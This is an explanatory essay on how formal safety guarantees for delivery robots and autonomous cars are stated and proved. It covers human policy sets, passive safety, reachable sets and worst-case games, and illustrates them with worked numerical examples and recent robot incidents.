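# Certifying a robot's safety among people, and the question of human-level safety for autonomous vehicles

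## What a safety guarantee for a moving robot says

A safety guarantee for a mobile robot is a mathematical proof that the robot will avoid a specified harm, such as hitting a pedestrian, as long as certain assumptions hold. Engineers look for such proofs for delivery robots, drones and driverless cars because these machines move among people, whose movements nobody can predict with certainty. Some of the assumptions are about the machine, such as that its brakes work and its sensors have enough range. Others are about the people, and these are harder to justify because engineers can't set requirements for pedestrians' behavior as they can for a robot's parts.

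A delivery robot is rolling along a pavement at 1 metre per second, a slow walking pace. A few metres ahead, a man stands at the kerb, looking at his phone. He may stay where he is, step back into the robot's path, stroll across it, or break into a run because his bus has come. The robot has to choose its speed before he does any of these things.

Researchers describe both the man and the robot by their *policies*, the rules that fix what each does in every situation. "Keep walking until the robot comes within a metre, then stop" is a policy, and so is "run straight at the robot". Nobody knows which policy the man is following, so whoever writes the guarantee defines a *policy set*, written Π, of all the human policies against which the robot must stay safe. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) first states assumptions about how the human behaves, then requires the robot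 to be safe with any human who acts within them.

The *safety property* is the exact condition that has to hold, so its wording matters. On 26 October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, a city bus braked sharply and collided with the robot, and standing passengers fell. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reported nine injuries. A guarantee that "the robot never touches a pedestrian" could have held throughout the accident, because the injured people were inside the bus. In other complaints, people say a robot hit them. Cortright (2026), in *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company for Repeatedly Striking*, reported the woman's lawsuit and the case of a New Jersey man who says a robot struck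 him on his bicycle.

Every guarantee also has limits of place and time. It applies only within the system's *operating domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system may run. Some guarantees extend only to the end of the *planning horizon*, which is how far ahead the robot plans its moves, often a few seconds.

### The general form

Put together, a guarantee reads as follows: for every human policy in Π, from every permitted starting state, and while the assumptions about sensing and the vehicle hold, the robot's policy keeps the safety property true. In symbols, for a robot policy $\pi_R$:

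$$\forall \pi_H \in \Pi,\quad \forall x_0 \in X_0,\quad \forall t \in [0,T]:\qquad A_t \;\Rightarrow\; x_t \in S$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, which consists of the positions, speeds and headings of the robot and the person. The robot follows $\pi_R$ and the person follows $\pi_H$, starting from the state $x_0$. The set of permitted starting states is $X_0$, and $T$ is the length of time the guarantee covers, which may be infinite. $A_t$ is the statement that the assumptions have held up to time $t$, and $S$ is the set of states in which the safety property is true.

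The robot's policy is chosen first and must then work for every human policy in the allowed set Π. The robot does not know whether a man will wait or run, so it cannot choose a separate policy for each case. It can react to what he does, but a single policy must cover both. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) uses the same ordering to define the largest set of states from which safety is possible: those from which some policy of the machine avoids failure at all future times, for all allowed human policies. The paper computes this set by solving a game against a virtual adversary who always picks the worst behaviour that Π allows. Because the adversary is the worst case, a robot that stays safe against it also stays safe around any human whose policy is in Π.

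Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved a fully specified guarantee. Their robot starts at rest and drives forward along curves. It can brake at a rate of at least $b$, it accelerates at no more than $A$, and its controller runs at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. The person may move in any direction, at any speed up to $V$, and change direction at will. In the basic theorem the person changes course only when the robot's controller runs, but a later theorem drops that restriction. The safety property is that the distance between robot and person stays above zero whenever the robot is moving, with no time limit.

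The robot earns this guarantee by checking one condition before it accelerates or picks a new curve. At speed $v$, its distance to the nearest person must exceed

$$\Big(v\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}A\varepsilon^2\Big) \;+\; \frac{u^2}{2b} \;+\; V\Big(\varepsilon + \frac{u}{b}\Big), \qquad u = v + A\varepsilon$$

$u$ is the highest speed the robot can reach before its controller runs again. The first bracket is the distance it covers during that delay, and $u^2/2b$ is the distance it then needs to brake to a stop. The last term is how far the person can come towards it during the delay and the braking. For the robot on the pavement, with $v$ and $V$ both at 1 m/s, $A$ and $b$ at 1 m/s² and a delay of 0.05 seconds, the three parts come to about 0.05, 0.55 and 1.1 metres. If the man is closer than their total of 1.7 metres, the robot must brake fully along the curve it is already on.

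### Weakening one part at a time

Each part of the formula can shrink while the others stay the same, and the result is still a correct theorem, so the words "provably safe" carry little information by themselves.

Derajić (2026) explains in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that a robot can be some way from a person and already be certain to hit him, because its speed or heading leaves no way out. No policy can prevent the collision from such a state, so a sound proof leaves it out of the set of starting states, $X_0$. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover cases where the robot ends up in such a state anyway, for instance when a child steps out from behind a van.

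The assumptions $A_t$ are easy to overlook, but *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) shows what can happen when one fails. The paper simulates racing cars under a learned driving policy and adds a safety filter, a program that overrides commands that would lead to a crash. At the tyre friction the filter was built for, the car crashed in 45 of 60 laps without the filter and in none with it. When the friction was lowered without adjusting the filter, a permissive version crashed in 10 of 60 laps. The proof was still correct, but it did not cover slippery tracks. A more cautious version completed all 60 laps at the lower friction because of its extra margin, but that is a good test result, not something a theorem guarantees.

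Sensing assumptions fail in the same way. *CoCoNav* (2026), a method for steering robots through crowds, distinguishes pedestrians who are physically present from those the robot currently tracks, and counts violations involving anyone present. A guarantee that covers only tracked people is much easier to get. According to The Machine Record, the robot's operator, Starship Technologies, attributed the misread signal in Tallinn to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals. Some proofs handle sensing errors by assuming a limit on their size. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares these proofs to driving with a speedometer that is never off by more than 5 miles per hour. A driver who keeps the reading 5 below the speed limit never speeds, provided that the assumed maximum error is correct.

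A safety guarantee can also be probabilistic. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) replaces the worst-case human with a random one, whose next action follows a probability distribution given everything that has happened so far, and its guarantee holds with high probability. Such guarantees have a failure threshold, δ, which is the largest probability of a violation that they allow over a stated period. How strict a given δ is depends on the length of that period. *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* (2021) gives an example in which δ is 0.001 for every 10-second planning horizon, which permits one violation per 10,000 seconds on average, or about one every three hours.

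The safety property can be weakened from "no contact" to "no contact while the robot is moving", as in the theorem of Mitsch and colleagues. Some weakening of this kind is unavoidable, because no robot can stop a determined person from running into it.

### A larger policy set means a slower robot

Expanding Π to include people who run as well as people who walk makes the guarantee stronger, because any guarantee for the larger set also holds for the smaller one. But adding human policies can only rule out robot policies, and those that remain tend to be slower.

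All the interesting guarantees lie between two extremes. If Π is empty, every robot is "safe against all policies in Π", including one that drives at full speed into the man at the kerb, because the set contains no policy for which the condition could fail. If the robot never moves, it satisfies "no contact while moving" against every human policy. Mitsch and colleagues mention this second controller ("just never move") as trivial, and Bajcsy and Fisac observe that if avoiding failure were enough, "we could simply not turn it on".

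The condition on distance requires a lower robot speed as the maximum obstacle speed, $V$, rises. With the same brakes and reaction delay, and the nearest obstacle 1.25 metres away, as in a corridor, the robot may travel at 1.48 m/s if obstacles never move. Mitsch and colleagues find that this limit falls to 0.77 m/s if obstacles may move at up to 1 m/s. Raising $V$ to 2 m/s in their condition lowers it to about 0.45 m/s. Once $V$ passes roughly 12.5 m/s, the speed of a car in town, the robot has to stand still.

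Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, describe how overly cautious predictions of where people might go can block every path, so that the robot slows down or stops. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *Safety with Agency* (2025) likewise traces overly conservative robots to early methods that guarded against the worst decision a human could make, and notes that some later methods adjust the assumed behaviour as the robot learns more about the person. *HumanHalo* (2025), which deals with drones flying near people, finds that earlier methods gave up either formal guarantees, efficient movement, realistic models of people, or the ability to scale.

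Designers therefore choose which human actions a guarantee covers. Bajcsy and Fisac describe a range from "maximally conservative", where the human may take any action, to "normative", where the designer excludes some actions, such as knowingly reckless ones. Two sets of human policies cannot always be ranked on this range, because neither may contain the other. For example, one set may cover people who turn in any direction at walking speed, and another may cover people who sprint but stay on the pavement. A guarantee for one of these sets does not imply a guarantee for the other.

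A robot that is free to move may still make no progress, because a person can keep stepping into its way. Mitsch and colleagues proved that their robot can cross an intersection, but they had to assume that the crossing obstacle stays above a minimum speed, so that it could not stop in the middle forever. A proof of progress thus needs a smaller Π than a proof of safety does.

### Proof, statistics and approval

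People use the phrase "certified safe" for three different things: a mathematical proof, a statistical record and an official approval.

A proof covers every case in its model, including infinitely many that nobody will ever test. But it cannot show whether the model is realistic, as Mitsch and colleagues stress. If the model assumes that pedestrians never exceed 2 m/s and a real one does, the theorem is still true but doesn't cover that person. Software on the robot can compare sensor readings with what the model allows and stop the robot when they disagree, but this check can fail if the sensors miss or misreport something.

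Statistical evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and, above all, real streets, which have the great advantage of including events that no modeller thought of. It can estimate, with some uncertainty, how often an event happens under the conditions in which the evidence was collected, but it cannot rule the event out. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) points out that a large mileage can mislead if most of it comes from the same quiet motorways. The paper cites an estimate of tens of billions of test miles for an acceptable level of assurance, while Strawn and Sokol cite hundreds of millions; the number depends heavily on the safety claim being tested. New software adds to the problem because the earlier miles were driven with the old version. Zhao and colleagues left open whether every update should require fresh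 tests.

An official approval is an agency's decision that a technology meets its standards and that the operator may use it. In the licensing model that Strawn and Sokol describe, an expert agency sets the standards and assesses the technology before anyone may use it. How much the approval implies about safety depends on the standards and the evidence. That evidence may take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2022 Zhao and colleagues found existing rules that required only checks of "a number of scenarios that are critical", which they considered a weak requirement.

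One system can have more than one of these. *Guaranteeing Functional Safety* (Täubig, Frese and colleagues, 2011) reports both computer-aided verification and certification of a collision-avoidance function for autonomous vehicles. The function dealt only with static obstacles. In the terms used here, Π held a single policy, "stand still", and certification added no others.

Two questions remain about any robot that moves among people: how large Π can be while the robot still makes progress, and whether the result amounts to human-level safety. Mathematics can answer the first for a given model of the robot and the street. The second requires measurement and a decision about which human drivers to count. Probabilistic guarantees may be far from human-level safety. In 2021, *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* put human drivers below a δ of 10⁻⁷ and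 found that work on such guarantees was using thresholds of 0.001 or more.

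## Choosing what "safe" means for the robot

The choice of safety property affects how many human policies a guarantee can cover. If the property is "no contact while the robot is moving" rather than "no contact", a proof can cover people who run in any direction. This is one of several properties roboticists have proposed that fall between "no collision ever" and "no collision that was the robot's fault".

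### No collision, ever

The strongest property is that the distance between the robot and everyone else stays above zero at all times, no matter who moves. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call an action by a car "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it at any later time. They argue that ordinary traffic can leave a car with no such action. Their example is a car with other cars all around it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

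- Every contact counts as a failure, including one that another driver causes.
- The other drivers may do anything their cars are physically able to do.
- The car in the middle has no way out, so a neighbour can reach it before it gets clear.
- The car has to drive in traffic where such positions occur.

Whatever the car in the middle does, a neighbouring driver can still cause a crash. If it holds its speed, the car on its left can swerve into it. If it brakes, the car behind can fail to brake and hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that every highway with more than two lanes leads to such positions, so forbidding them "amounts to staying in the parking lot". Even there, another driver could hit the parked car.

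The conclusion follows from the premises, so any property that a car can satisfy in traffic must omit at least one of them.

### Never entering an inevitable collision state

*Inevitable collision states*, a 2004 paper by Fraichard and Asama, gives this name to states from which the robot will eventually collide whatever path it takes, like those left out of $X_0$ in the previous section. Suppose a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² is heading for a wall too wide to steer around. It is in an inevitable collision state once the wall is closer than the robot's braking distance, which is 0.5 metres at 1 m/s and 2 metres at 2 m/s. *The region of inevitable collision*, a section of a robotics textbook, likewise shows the region growing with the square of the speed. The textbook distinguishes being in this region from being trapped. A car that cannot reverse out of a dead-end alley is trapped, but it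 can still avoid a collision by stopping.

If the robot knows how everyone else will move, always avoiding states in which a collision is inevitable is the same as never colliding. A robot that enters such a state will collide, and a robot that collides is in one by the moment of impact. This equivalence fails when the robot has only a forecast. Suppose the car in the middle of the motorway predicts that its neighbours will keep to their lanes. On that forecast a collision is not inevitable, and the car can drive on. If a neighbour then swerves into it, the car has collided without entering any state where the forecast implied an inevitable collision. Relying on a forecast therefore drops the assumption that other drivers may do anything.

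A designer who keeps that premise is no better off, because if the neighbouring cars behave in the worst possible way, the car in the middle is already in an inevitable collision state. Writing later about self-driving vehicles, Fraichard describes this difficulty as general, because the set of positions that each obstacle might occupy grows with time until it covers everything and leaves no safe path. Inevitable collision states are also hard to compute. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations are either overly conservative or fail to provide proper guarantees. The paper achieved safety without a time limit in two special cases, but according to it, this is not possible in general.

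### Coming to rest before any contact

Fraichard answers with the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing." The usual way to guarantee less is to exclude contacts that happen while the robot is standing still.

*Passive friendly safety* is the more demanding version. The robot must be at rest before any contact, and it must have stopped early enough for the other party to avoid the contact too. Mitsch and colleagues, who credit the idea to Maček and colleagues (2009), express this in the 2017 version of their work as a minimum distance $d$ that the robot keeps from the other party while it is moving:

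$$d > \frac{V^2}{2b_o} + \tau V$$

Here $V$ is the other party's highest speed, $\tau$ is their longest reaction time and $b_o$ is their minimum braking capability. The right-hand side is the distance they need to react and stop. A pedestrian who looks up therefore has room to stop, but passive friendly safety still permits contact if a pedestrian never looks up and walks into the stationary robot.

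*Passive safety*, the weaker version, requires "no contact while the robot is moving". Mitsch and colleagues concede that this allows a robot to "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places". For example, a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s, with a reaction time of 1 second and brakes that slow her at 2.5 m/s², needs 10 metres to stop. A robot that comes to rest 3 metres in front of her is passively safe, even though she hits it.

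Passive safety would still prevent all collisions if everyone on the street followed it, because a collision needs at least one moving party, and that party would have broken the rule.

Passive safety and the avoidance of inevitable collision states are the same thing around walls and parked cars, but they can differ around moving people. If a robot has stopped and a runner is heading towards it at full speed from half a metre away, a collision is inevitable, but the robot is still passively safe. Some papers treat the two as the same in general. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) does so on the grounds that both amount to a full stop before a potential collision.

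### No collision for which the robot is to blame

Passive safety is already a crude rule of blame, under which whoever was moving is at fault. A designer can replace it with better rules and promise that the robot will never be to blame for a collision. Precisely, this means that the robot always follows its part of the rules. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) states that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it respects the framework's principles. Such rules must be written carefully. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a driver who hits the car in front is normally responsible, but not if the front car was rolling backwards down a hill.

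The car in the middle of the motorway can satisfy this property at full speed. If another car swerves into it, the collision violates passive safety because the first car was moving, even though it broke no rule. This property still places no limits on what other drivers may do, but it doesn't count the collisions they cause.

A standard based on blame is weaker than passive safety in some cases but stricter in others. A car that stops in a motorway lane for no reason is passively safe, because it is at rest before anyone hits it, but it may well be to blame for the crash.

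The main danger is that such a guarantee can be empty. If the rules never blamed the robot, the guarantee would hold however many people the robot ran over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require that the rules fit the way people interpret the law, and that no accidents would happen if everybody followed them. The second requirement is a good check on the rules, but it only describes streets where everyone complies. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* states that its safety proof assumes other vehicles respect the principles, since safety is otherwise "often unachievable", so anyone who quotes the promise of no collisions should also state that assumption.

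A short time horizon can also weaken a safety guarantee. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) adopts the aim that self-driving cars never cause an accident, but the guarantee it describes covers only the next one or two seconds.

The choice of safety property can change a robot's test results by a large factor. *EvoPlan* (2026) sorts simulated collisions between a robot and people by cause, over 1,839 episodes. Adding a safety filter, or shield, reduced the number of episodes that ended in a collision from 696 to 341. All 341 count as failures under passive safety, because the robot was moving. But only 44 involved a person in front of the robot, where stopping would have prevented the contact. In the others, the person's path crossed the robot's from the side or from behind. The robot's failure rate with the shield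 is therefore 18.5% under passive safety and 2.4% under a rule that makes it responsible only for people ahead.

*EvoPlan* also reports no cases of a person walking into a stationary robot, but this is an artefact of the simulator, which registers a collision only when something blocks a move by the robot. A simulator that works this way cannot distinguish passive safety from "no collision ever".

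### How the machine-checked proofs work

Passive and passive friendly safety are precise enough for a computer to check a proof that a robot has them, which is an advantage over vaguer notions of careful driving. In *On Provably Safe Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robotic Ground Vehicles* (2013), Mitsch, Ghorbal and Platzer proved both properties for a wheeled robot. With Vogelbacher, they later added theorems, including one for robots whose sensors don't cover every direction.

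The proofs concern a *hybrid system*, a model that combines separate decisions with continuous motion. In each cycle of the model, the obstacle, which may be a person, first picks a direction and speed. The robot then brakes fully, stays where it is if it has already stopped, or accelerates along a new curve if the obstacle is far enough away. Both move until the robot's controller runs again, when the next cycle begins.

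Mitsch and colleagues state each safety theorem in a logic made for such systems. The basic form is

$$\phi \rightarrow [\text{model}]\,\psi$$

which means that if the starting conditions $\phi$ hold, then the safety property $\psi$ holds after every possible run of the model. For passive safety, the proof rests on an *invariant*, a statement that remains true each time the loop repeats. While the robot moves at speed $v$,

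$$d > \frac{v^2}{2b} + V\,\frac{v}{b}$$

This is the separation condition from the previous section with the controller's delay set to zero. When the robot brakes, the gap closes at no more than $v + V$ metres per second. The right-hand side shrinks at that maximum rate, so the inequality holds until the robot stops.

Before accelerating, the robot checks the full condition, which leaves enough room for the invariant to hold at the end of the delay. If the check fails, the robot can still brake safely along its current curve, because it checked that curve earlier.

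Passive friendly safety needs a further kind of theorem. Mitsch and colleagues prove that once the robot has stopped, there is at least one run in which the obstacle stops without touching it. They can't prove that the obstacle stops in every run, because a person can always choose to keep walking.

A theorem prover called KeYmaera checked the proofs. It carried out 85% of the steps automatically, while the researchers supplied the invariants and simplified some of the arithmetic. They used its successor, KeYmaera X, for the 2017 version.

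Further theorems allow for errors in the robot's sensors and brakes, and each allowance lengthens the separation distance. The table applies these conditions to the delivery robot from the previous section, which travels at 1 m/s near a man who may also move at 1 m/s. Each row after the first changes one thing.

| Assumption | Distance needed before accelerating |
|---|---|
| Passive safety, delay of 0.05 seconds, no errors | 1.70 m |
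| Robot's estimate of its position off by up to 0.2 m | 1.90 m |
| Robot's estimate of its speed off by up to 0.1 m/s | 1.92 m |
| Brakes may work at only half strength | 3.30 m |
| Delay of 0.5 seconds | 3.75 m |
| Passive friendly safety, if the man reacts within 1 second and slows by 1 m/s² | 3.20 m |

In this example, a slow controller or weak brakes increase the required distance far more than modest sensor errors do. The real distances may be larger than those in the example because the proofs simplify the arithmetic by replacing circles around the robot with squares, which can increase the required distance by up to 41%, depending on the direction of the obstacle.

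Mitsch and colleagues treat errors in position, speed and braking in separate theorems, so a robot with all three kinds of error needs a further proof. The theorem on speed errors also assumes that the robot can tell when it has stopped. This is reasonable for most wheeled robots, but passive safety depends on it completely.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Every safety property based on stopping faces the objection that a robot can do harm while standing still. A cyclist can hit a stationary robot, for example, and a robot stopped in faster traffic can cause worse collisions.

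Passive safety is too weak for a motorway because it permits a car to stop in its lane and let the next driver crash into it. Its separation condition is also too strict, because it ignores lanes. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop, and another car at the same speed could cover 150 metres in that time. Even with no reaction delay, the car would need 225 metres between itself and every other vehicle, including those behind it and in the next lane. The controller would have to brake whenever another vehicle came closer, so in normal traffic it would soon bring the car to a dangerous stop.

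Even if the definition of safety excludes some contacts, a car in the middle of the motorway is not passively safe at speed, because a neighbouring vehicle can hit it before it has stopped. It is passively safe when standing in a traffic jam. Passive friendly safety requires longer distances. If other drivers need up to 1.5 seconds to react and brake as hard as the car does, the car must keep another 120 metres clear.

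A train approaching a level crossing at 30 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 450 metres to stop, plus 60 metres if the driver takes 2 seconds to react. Under passive safety, the robot may stop on the rails at any time before the train hits it. Passive friendly safety forbids this when a train is within 510 metres. But the robot could break down on the rails when no train is near, and a later train could come round a bend only 200 metres away. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the driver reacts within $\tau$ seconds, and a driver cannot react to a robot hidden behind a bend. The obvious remedy is a different safety property that forbids the robot from ever being at rest on the rails.

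Passive friendly safety also does not account for the harm that hard braking can do to people like the standing bus passengers in Tallinn. Once the driver has reacted, a bus travelling at 10 m/s needs about 8 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², and 50 metres if it brakes at a gentle 1 m/s². The theorem is correct whichever value the designer chooses for $b_o$, but only the lower value protects standing passengers.

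The usual reply to the objection is that the safety property must fit the operating domain. Mitsch and colleagues take this view in the 2017 version, where they argue that stopping for someone close behind may be right among pedestrians but is "not helpful when driving on the lanes of a road". The reply is convincing for a pavement. Someone who walks into a stationary robot at 1 m/s will rarely be seriously hurt, and a designer who tolerates such bumps gets a guarantee that covers people moving in any direction, up to a maximum speed.

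This reply works less well for robots that cross from one domain into another, as delivery robots do at every kerb. They need a safety property that changes with location. A robot might have to be passively safe on the pavement, keep a cyclist's stopping distance on a cycle path, and never stop on rails. The last requirement is hard to combine with a large policy set, because a person who steps in front of the robot as it leaves the rails can force it to choose between stopping on the track and hitting them. To rule this out, the robot must wait until the far side is so clear that nobody could get there in time to block it, or the designer must exclude from Π any policy under which a person would block it.

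## Starting from every movement a person could physically make

Before excluding anyone from Π, a designer can work out how much keeping everyone in would restrict the robot. People have a top speed, and they need time to speed up, stop or turn. The largest useful policy set has only these two limits. Within them, the man at the kerb can wait, stroll across or run straight at the robot, for any reason or none. Without a limit on his speed, he could be anywhere a moment later, and the robot could never move safely.

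### Computing where a person could be

Π contains infinitely many policies, so a robot cannot test its plan against each one. It can instead compute the person's *reachable set*, which contains all the positions and speeds the person could have at a given moment. A plan that avoids this set is safe against every policy in Π.

Liu, Roehm and colleagues, in *Provably Safe Motion of Mobile Robots in Human Environments*, compute the set for a pedestrian at position $p_0$ who is walking with velocity $v_0$. If his acceleration never exceeds $a$, then after $t$ seconds he is within $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$ of the place he would have reached by walking straight on. If his speed never exceeds $V$, he is also within $Vt$ of where he started. He must therefore be in the overlap of two discs:

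$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{p : \|p - (p_0 + v_0 t)\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}at^2\} \;\cap\; \{p : \|p - p_0\| \le Vt\}$$

Liu and colleagues set $a$ to 0.6 m/s² and $V$ to 2 m/s. For a man walking at 1.2 m/s, the positions he could reach after one second fill a disc of radius 0.3 metres, centred 1.2 metres ahead of him. The speed limit alone would allow a disc of radius 2 metres around his starting point, with 44 times the area. The speed limit rules out positions in the set only after about 2.7 seconds. The robot then enlarges the set to allow for the width of his body and for errors in measuring his position and speed, making the radius at one second roughly 0.8 metres.

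For more complicated shapes, a program can advance the set in small time steps. Kochdumper and Bak (2023), in *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets*, use this rule for a car's position and speed along its lane:

$$\mathcal{R}(t_{i+1}) = A\,\mathcal{R}(t_i) \oplus B\,[-a_{\max}, a_{\max}], \qquad A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \Delta t \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{bmatrix} \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta t^2 \\ \Delta t \end{bmatrix}$$

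$A$ moves every state in the set forward at its current speed for one step of length $\Delta t$. The symbol ⊕ means taking each state in the set and adding to it, in turn, every change that the permitted accelerations could cause. If a man is standing still and can accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s², then after one step of half a second he is at most 0.075 metres away, moving at up to 0.3 m/s. After two steps he is at most 0.3 metres away, moving at up to 0.6 m/s, which agrees with the formula for the disc.

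Liu and colleagues tested whether real people stay within such limits. They generated 20,084 test cases from video of 420 pedestrians on a street in Zurich, and checked whether the pedestrians stayed inside their reachable sets for 1.6 seconds. Pedestrians left the sets in 241 cases, of which 229 involved people moving faster than 2 m/s and 12 involved people changing direction too quickly. The test checks the acceleration limit less well than the speed limit, because the researchers had estimated the acceleration limit from the same video. They conclude that the model suits closed sites such as production plants, where an employer can require people to walk. For other places they suggest higher limits, or switching to a more cautious model when someone starts behaving unusually.

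### Checking the plan and keeping a fallback

The robot of Liu and colleagues checks each new command before carrying it out. In every planning cycle it does the following:

1. It takes the next command from its planner and adds full braking to a standstill.
2. It computes the space it would occupy at each moment until it stops, and the reachable set of every pedestrian at the same moments.
3. If the robot's space and a pedestrian's set never overlap at the same moment, it stores the whole manoeuvre and carries out the command.
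4. If they do overlap, it rejects the command and continues with the manoeuvre it stored in the previous cycle.

If a new command fails the check, the robot brakes using the stored manoeuvre, called the *fallback manoeuvre*. It has already checked this manoeuvre against everything the pedestrian could do until the robot came to rest. That check covered whatever he has done since, so the rest of the manoeuvre is still safe. The robot begins at rest, with "stay still" as its first fallback, so by induction it always has a safe fallback. It can drive on as soon as a new command passes, even if it hasn't yet stopped.

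This argument proves passive safety only for people whose movements stay within the limits. It also requires the robot to stop within a known time. Wheeled robots can usually do so, but a walking humanoid must keep its balance while stopping. According to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), the stopping time depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride. The study therefore bases its separation distance on the longest stopping time measured, and does not call the distance certified.

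### A game against the worst-case human

Liu and colleagues' check accounts for only one escape, braking, so a robot fails if braking would not be enough to avoid someone, even if swerving would. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* accounts for every possible escape by solving a game like Bajcsy and Fisac's, against an opponent who may use any movement in Π.

The calculation works backwards from failure. Let $\ell(x)$ be a safety margin, positive in states $x$ where the safety property holds and negative where it fails. The value of the game, $W$, is the smallest margin that will occur from now on if both sides play as well as they can. It equals $\ell(x)$ at the end of the period, and at each earlier time step

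$$W(x,t) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_{u}\,\min_{d}\, W\big(x + f(x,u,d)\,\Delta t,\; t + \Delta t\big)\Big\}$$

Here $u$ is the robot's action, $d$ is the person's, and $f$ describes how the two change the state. The robot chooses first and the person responds, which gives the person the advantage. If $W$ is positive, the robot has a policy that keeps it safe whatever the person does. If $W$ is negative, some human behaviour in Π can defeat every policy the robot has.

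When a robot drives straight at a person and the property to be guaranteed is passive safety, the game can be solved by hand. The robot's best move is to brake fully, and the person's most dangerous move is to approach at top speed. The robot is safe exactly when the gap exceeds $v^2/2b + Vv/b$, which is the inequality Mitsch and colleagues used as their invariant.

Most problems have no such formula, so a computer stores $W$ on a grid of states. With 100 values for each variable, a grid over the gap and the robot's speed has 10,000 points. On a flat floor, the person's relative position takes two variables and the robot's heading and speed take two more, which makes 100 million points. Adding the two components of the person's velocity makes a trillion points, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. A second person adds four variables and brings the total to 10²⁰ points.

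Each added variable multiplies the computation by 100, so faster computers help only a little. *HumanHalo*, the 2025 paper on drones flying near people, describes the full game between a drone and human bodies in three dimensions as intractable for this reason. Checking forward reachable sets takes much less computation, because each additional person adds only one set to compare. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is practical for problems that need few variables. Vorbach (2022), in *Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles Beyond Collision Avoidance*, applied it to driving on public roads and implemented the control methods in DriveWorks, Nvidia's software for autonomous vehicles.

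### An indoor robot and a car in town

Two examples show what these worst-case sets mean for speed. Both limit only the person's speed, as if people could reach a full run instantly.

| | Indoor robot | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 m/s | 13 m/s |
| Reaction time | 0.3 s | 0.5 s |
| Braking | 1 m/s² | 7 m/s² |
| Time to stop | 1.3 s | 2.4 s |
| Distance to stop | 0.8 m | 19 m |
| Person's top speed | 1.6 m/s | 3 m/s |
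| Distance the person covers in that time | 2.1 m | 7 m |

The indoor robot travels 0.3 metres while it reacts and 0.5 metres while it brakes. A person walking towards it covers 2.1 metres in the same 1.3 seconds, so the robot needs a gap of about 2.9 metres. *Safe physical HRI* (2019), which deals with industrial robot arms, divides the separation distance the same way and adds allowances for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach in before the sensors detect it.

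Most of the 2.9 metres comes from the person's movement, so better brakes help mainly by shortening the time the person has to move. Slowing down also helps, up to a point. At 0.5 m/s the robot needs about 1.6 metres, and to pass someone a metre away it must slow to about 0.3 m/s. If the person is closer than 0.48 metres, the robot must not start moving, because the person could reach it during its reaction time.

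At 13 m/s (47 km/h), the car travels 6.5 metres before its brakes act and another 12 metres while braking. If nobody is near the road, it only needs the next 19 metres to be clear. But a person running at 3 m/s covers about 7 metres in the time the car takes to stop, enough to cross a pavement and reach the middle of the lane. The car must therefore slow down whenever somebody ahead is within 7 metres of its path, even if they are facing the other way.

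How much the car must slow depends on how close people are. Someone standing 2 metres from its path could reach it in 0.67 seconds. The car takes 0.5 seconds to react, and in the remaining 0.17 seconds it can stop only from about 1.2 m/s, which is slower than most people walk. Even at 3 metres the limit is 3.5 m/s, or about 13 km/h. A car with this guarantee would have to drive at such speeds along any street with a busy pavement.

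An acceleration limit could change the result. Under the 0.6 m/s² limit used by Liu and colleagues, someone standing still could move only 1.7 metres in 2.4 seconds, so the car could almost pass them at full speed. But at that rate a person would need five seconds to reach 3 m/s. The limit describes people walking, and anyone who suddenly runs after a ball will exceed it.

### What machinery standards assume about people

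Engineers who install robots in factories have long had to choose such limits, and many take them from International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. Liu and colleagues found opposite assumptions about human movement in the editions available in 2017. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, treats people as if they always stop. ISO 13855, on where to place sensors and barriers around machines, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, treat them as if they always keep moving at full speed.

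Assuming that people stop makes the robot's task easier, but the assumption applies only in limited settings. The current edition of ISO 3691-4 (ISO, 2023) excludes public roads and trucks intended for public zones, which it defines as spaces open to people without specific training, instruction or awareness. A city cannot train everyone who uses a pavement to keep clear of a truck the way a warehouse can train its staff.

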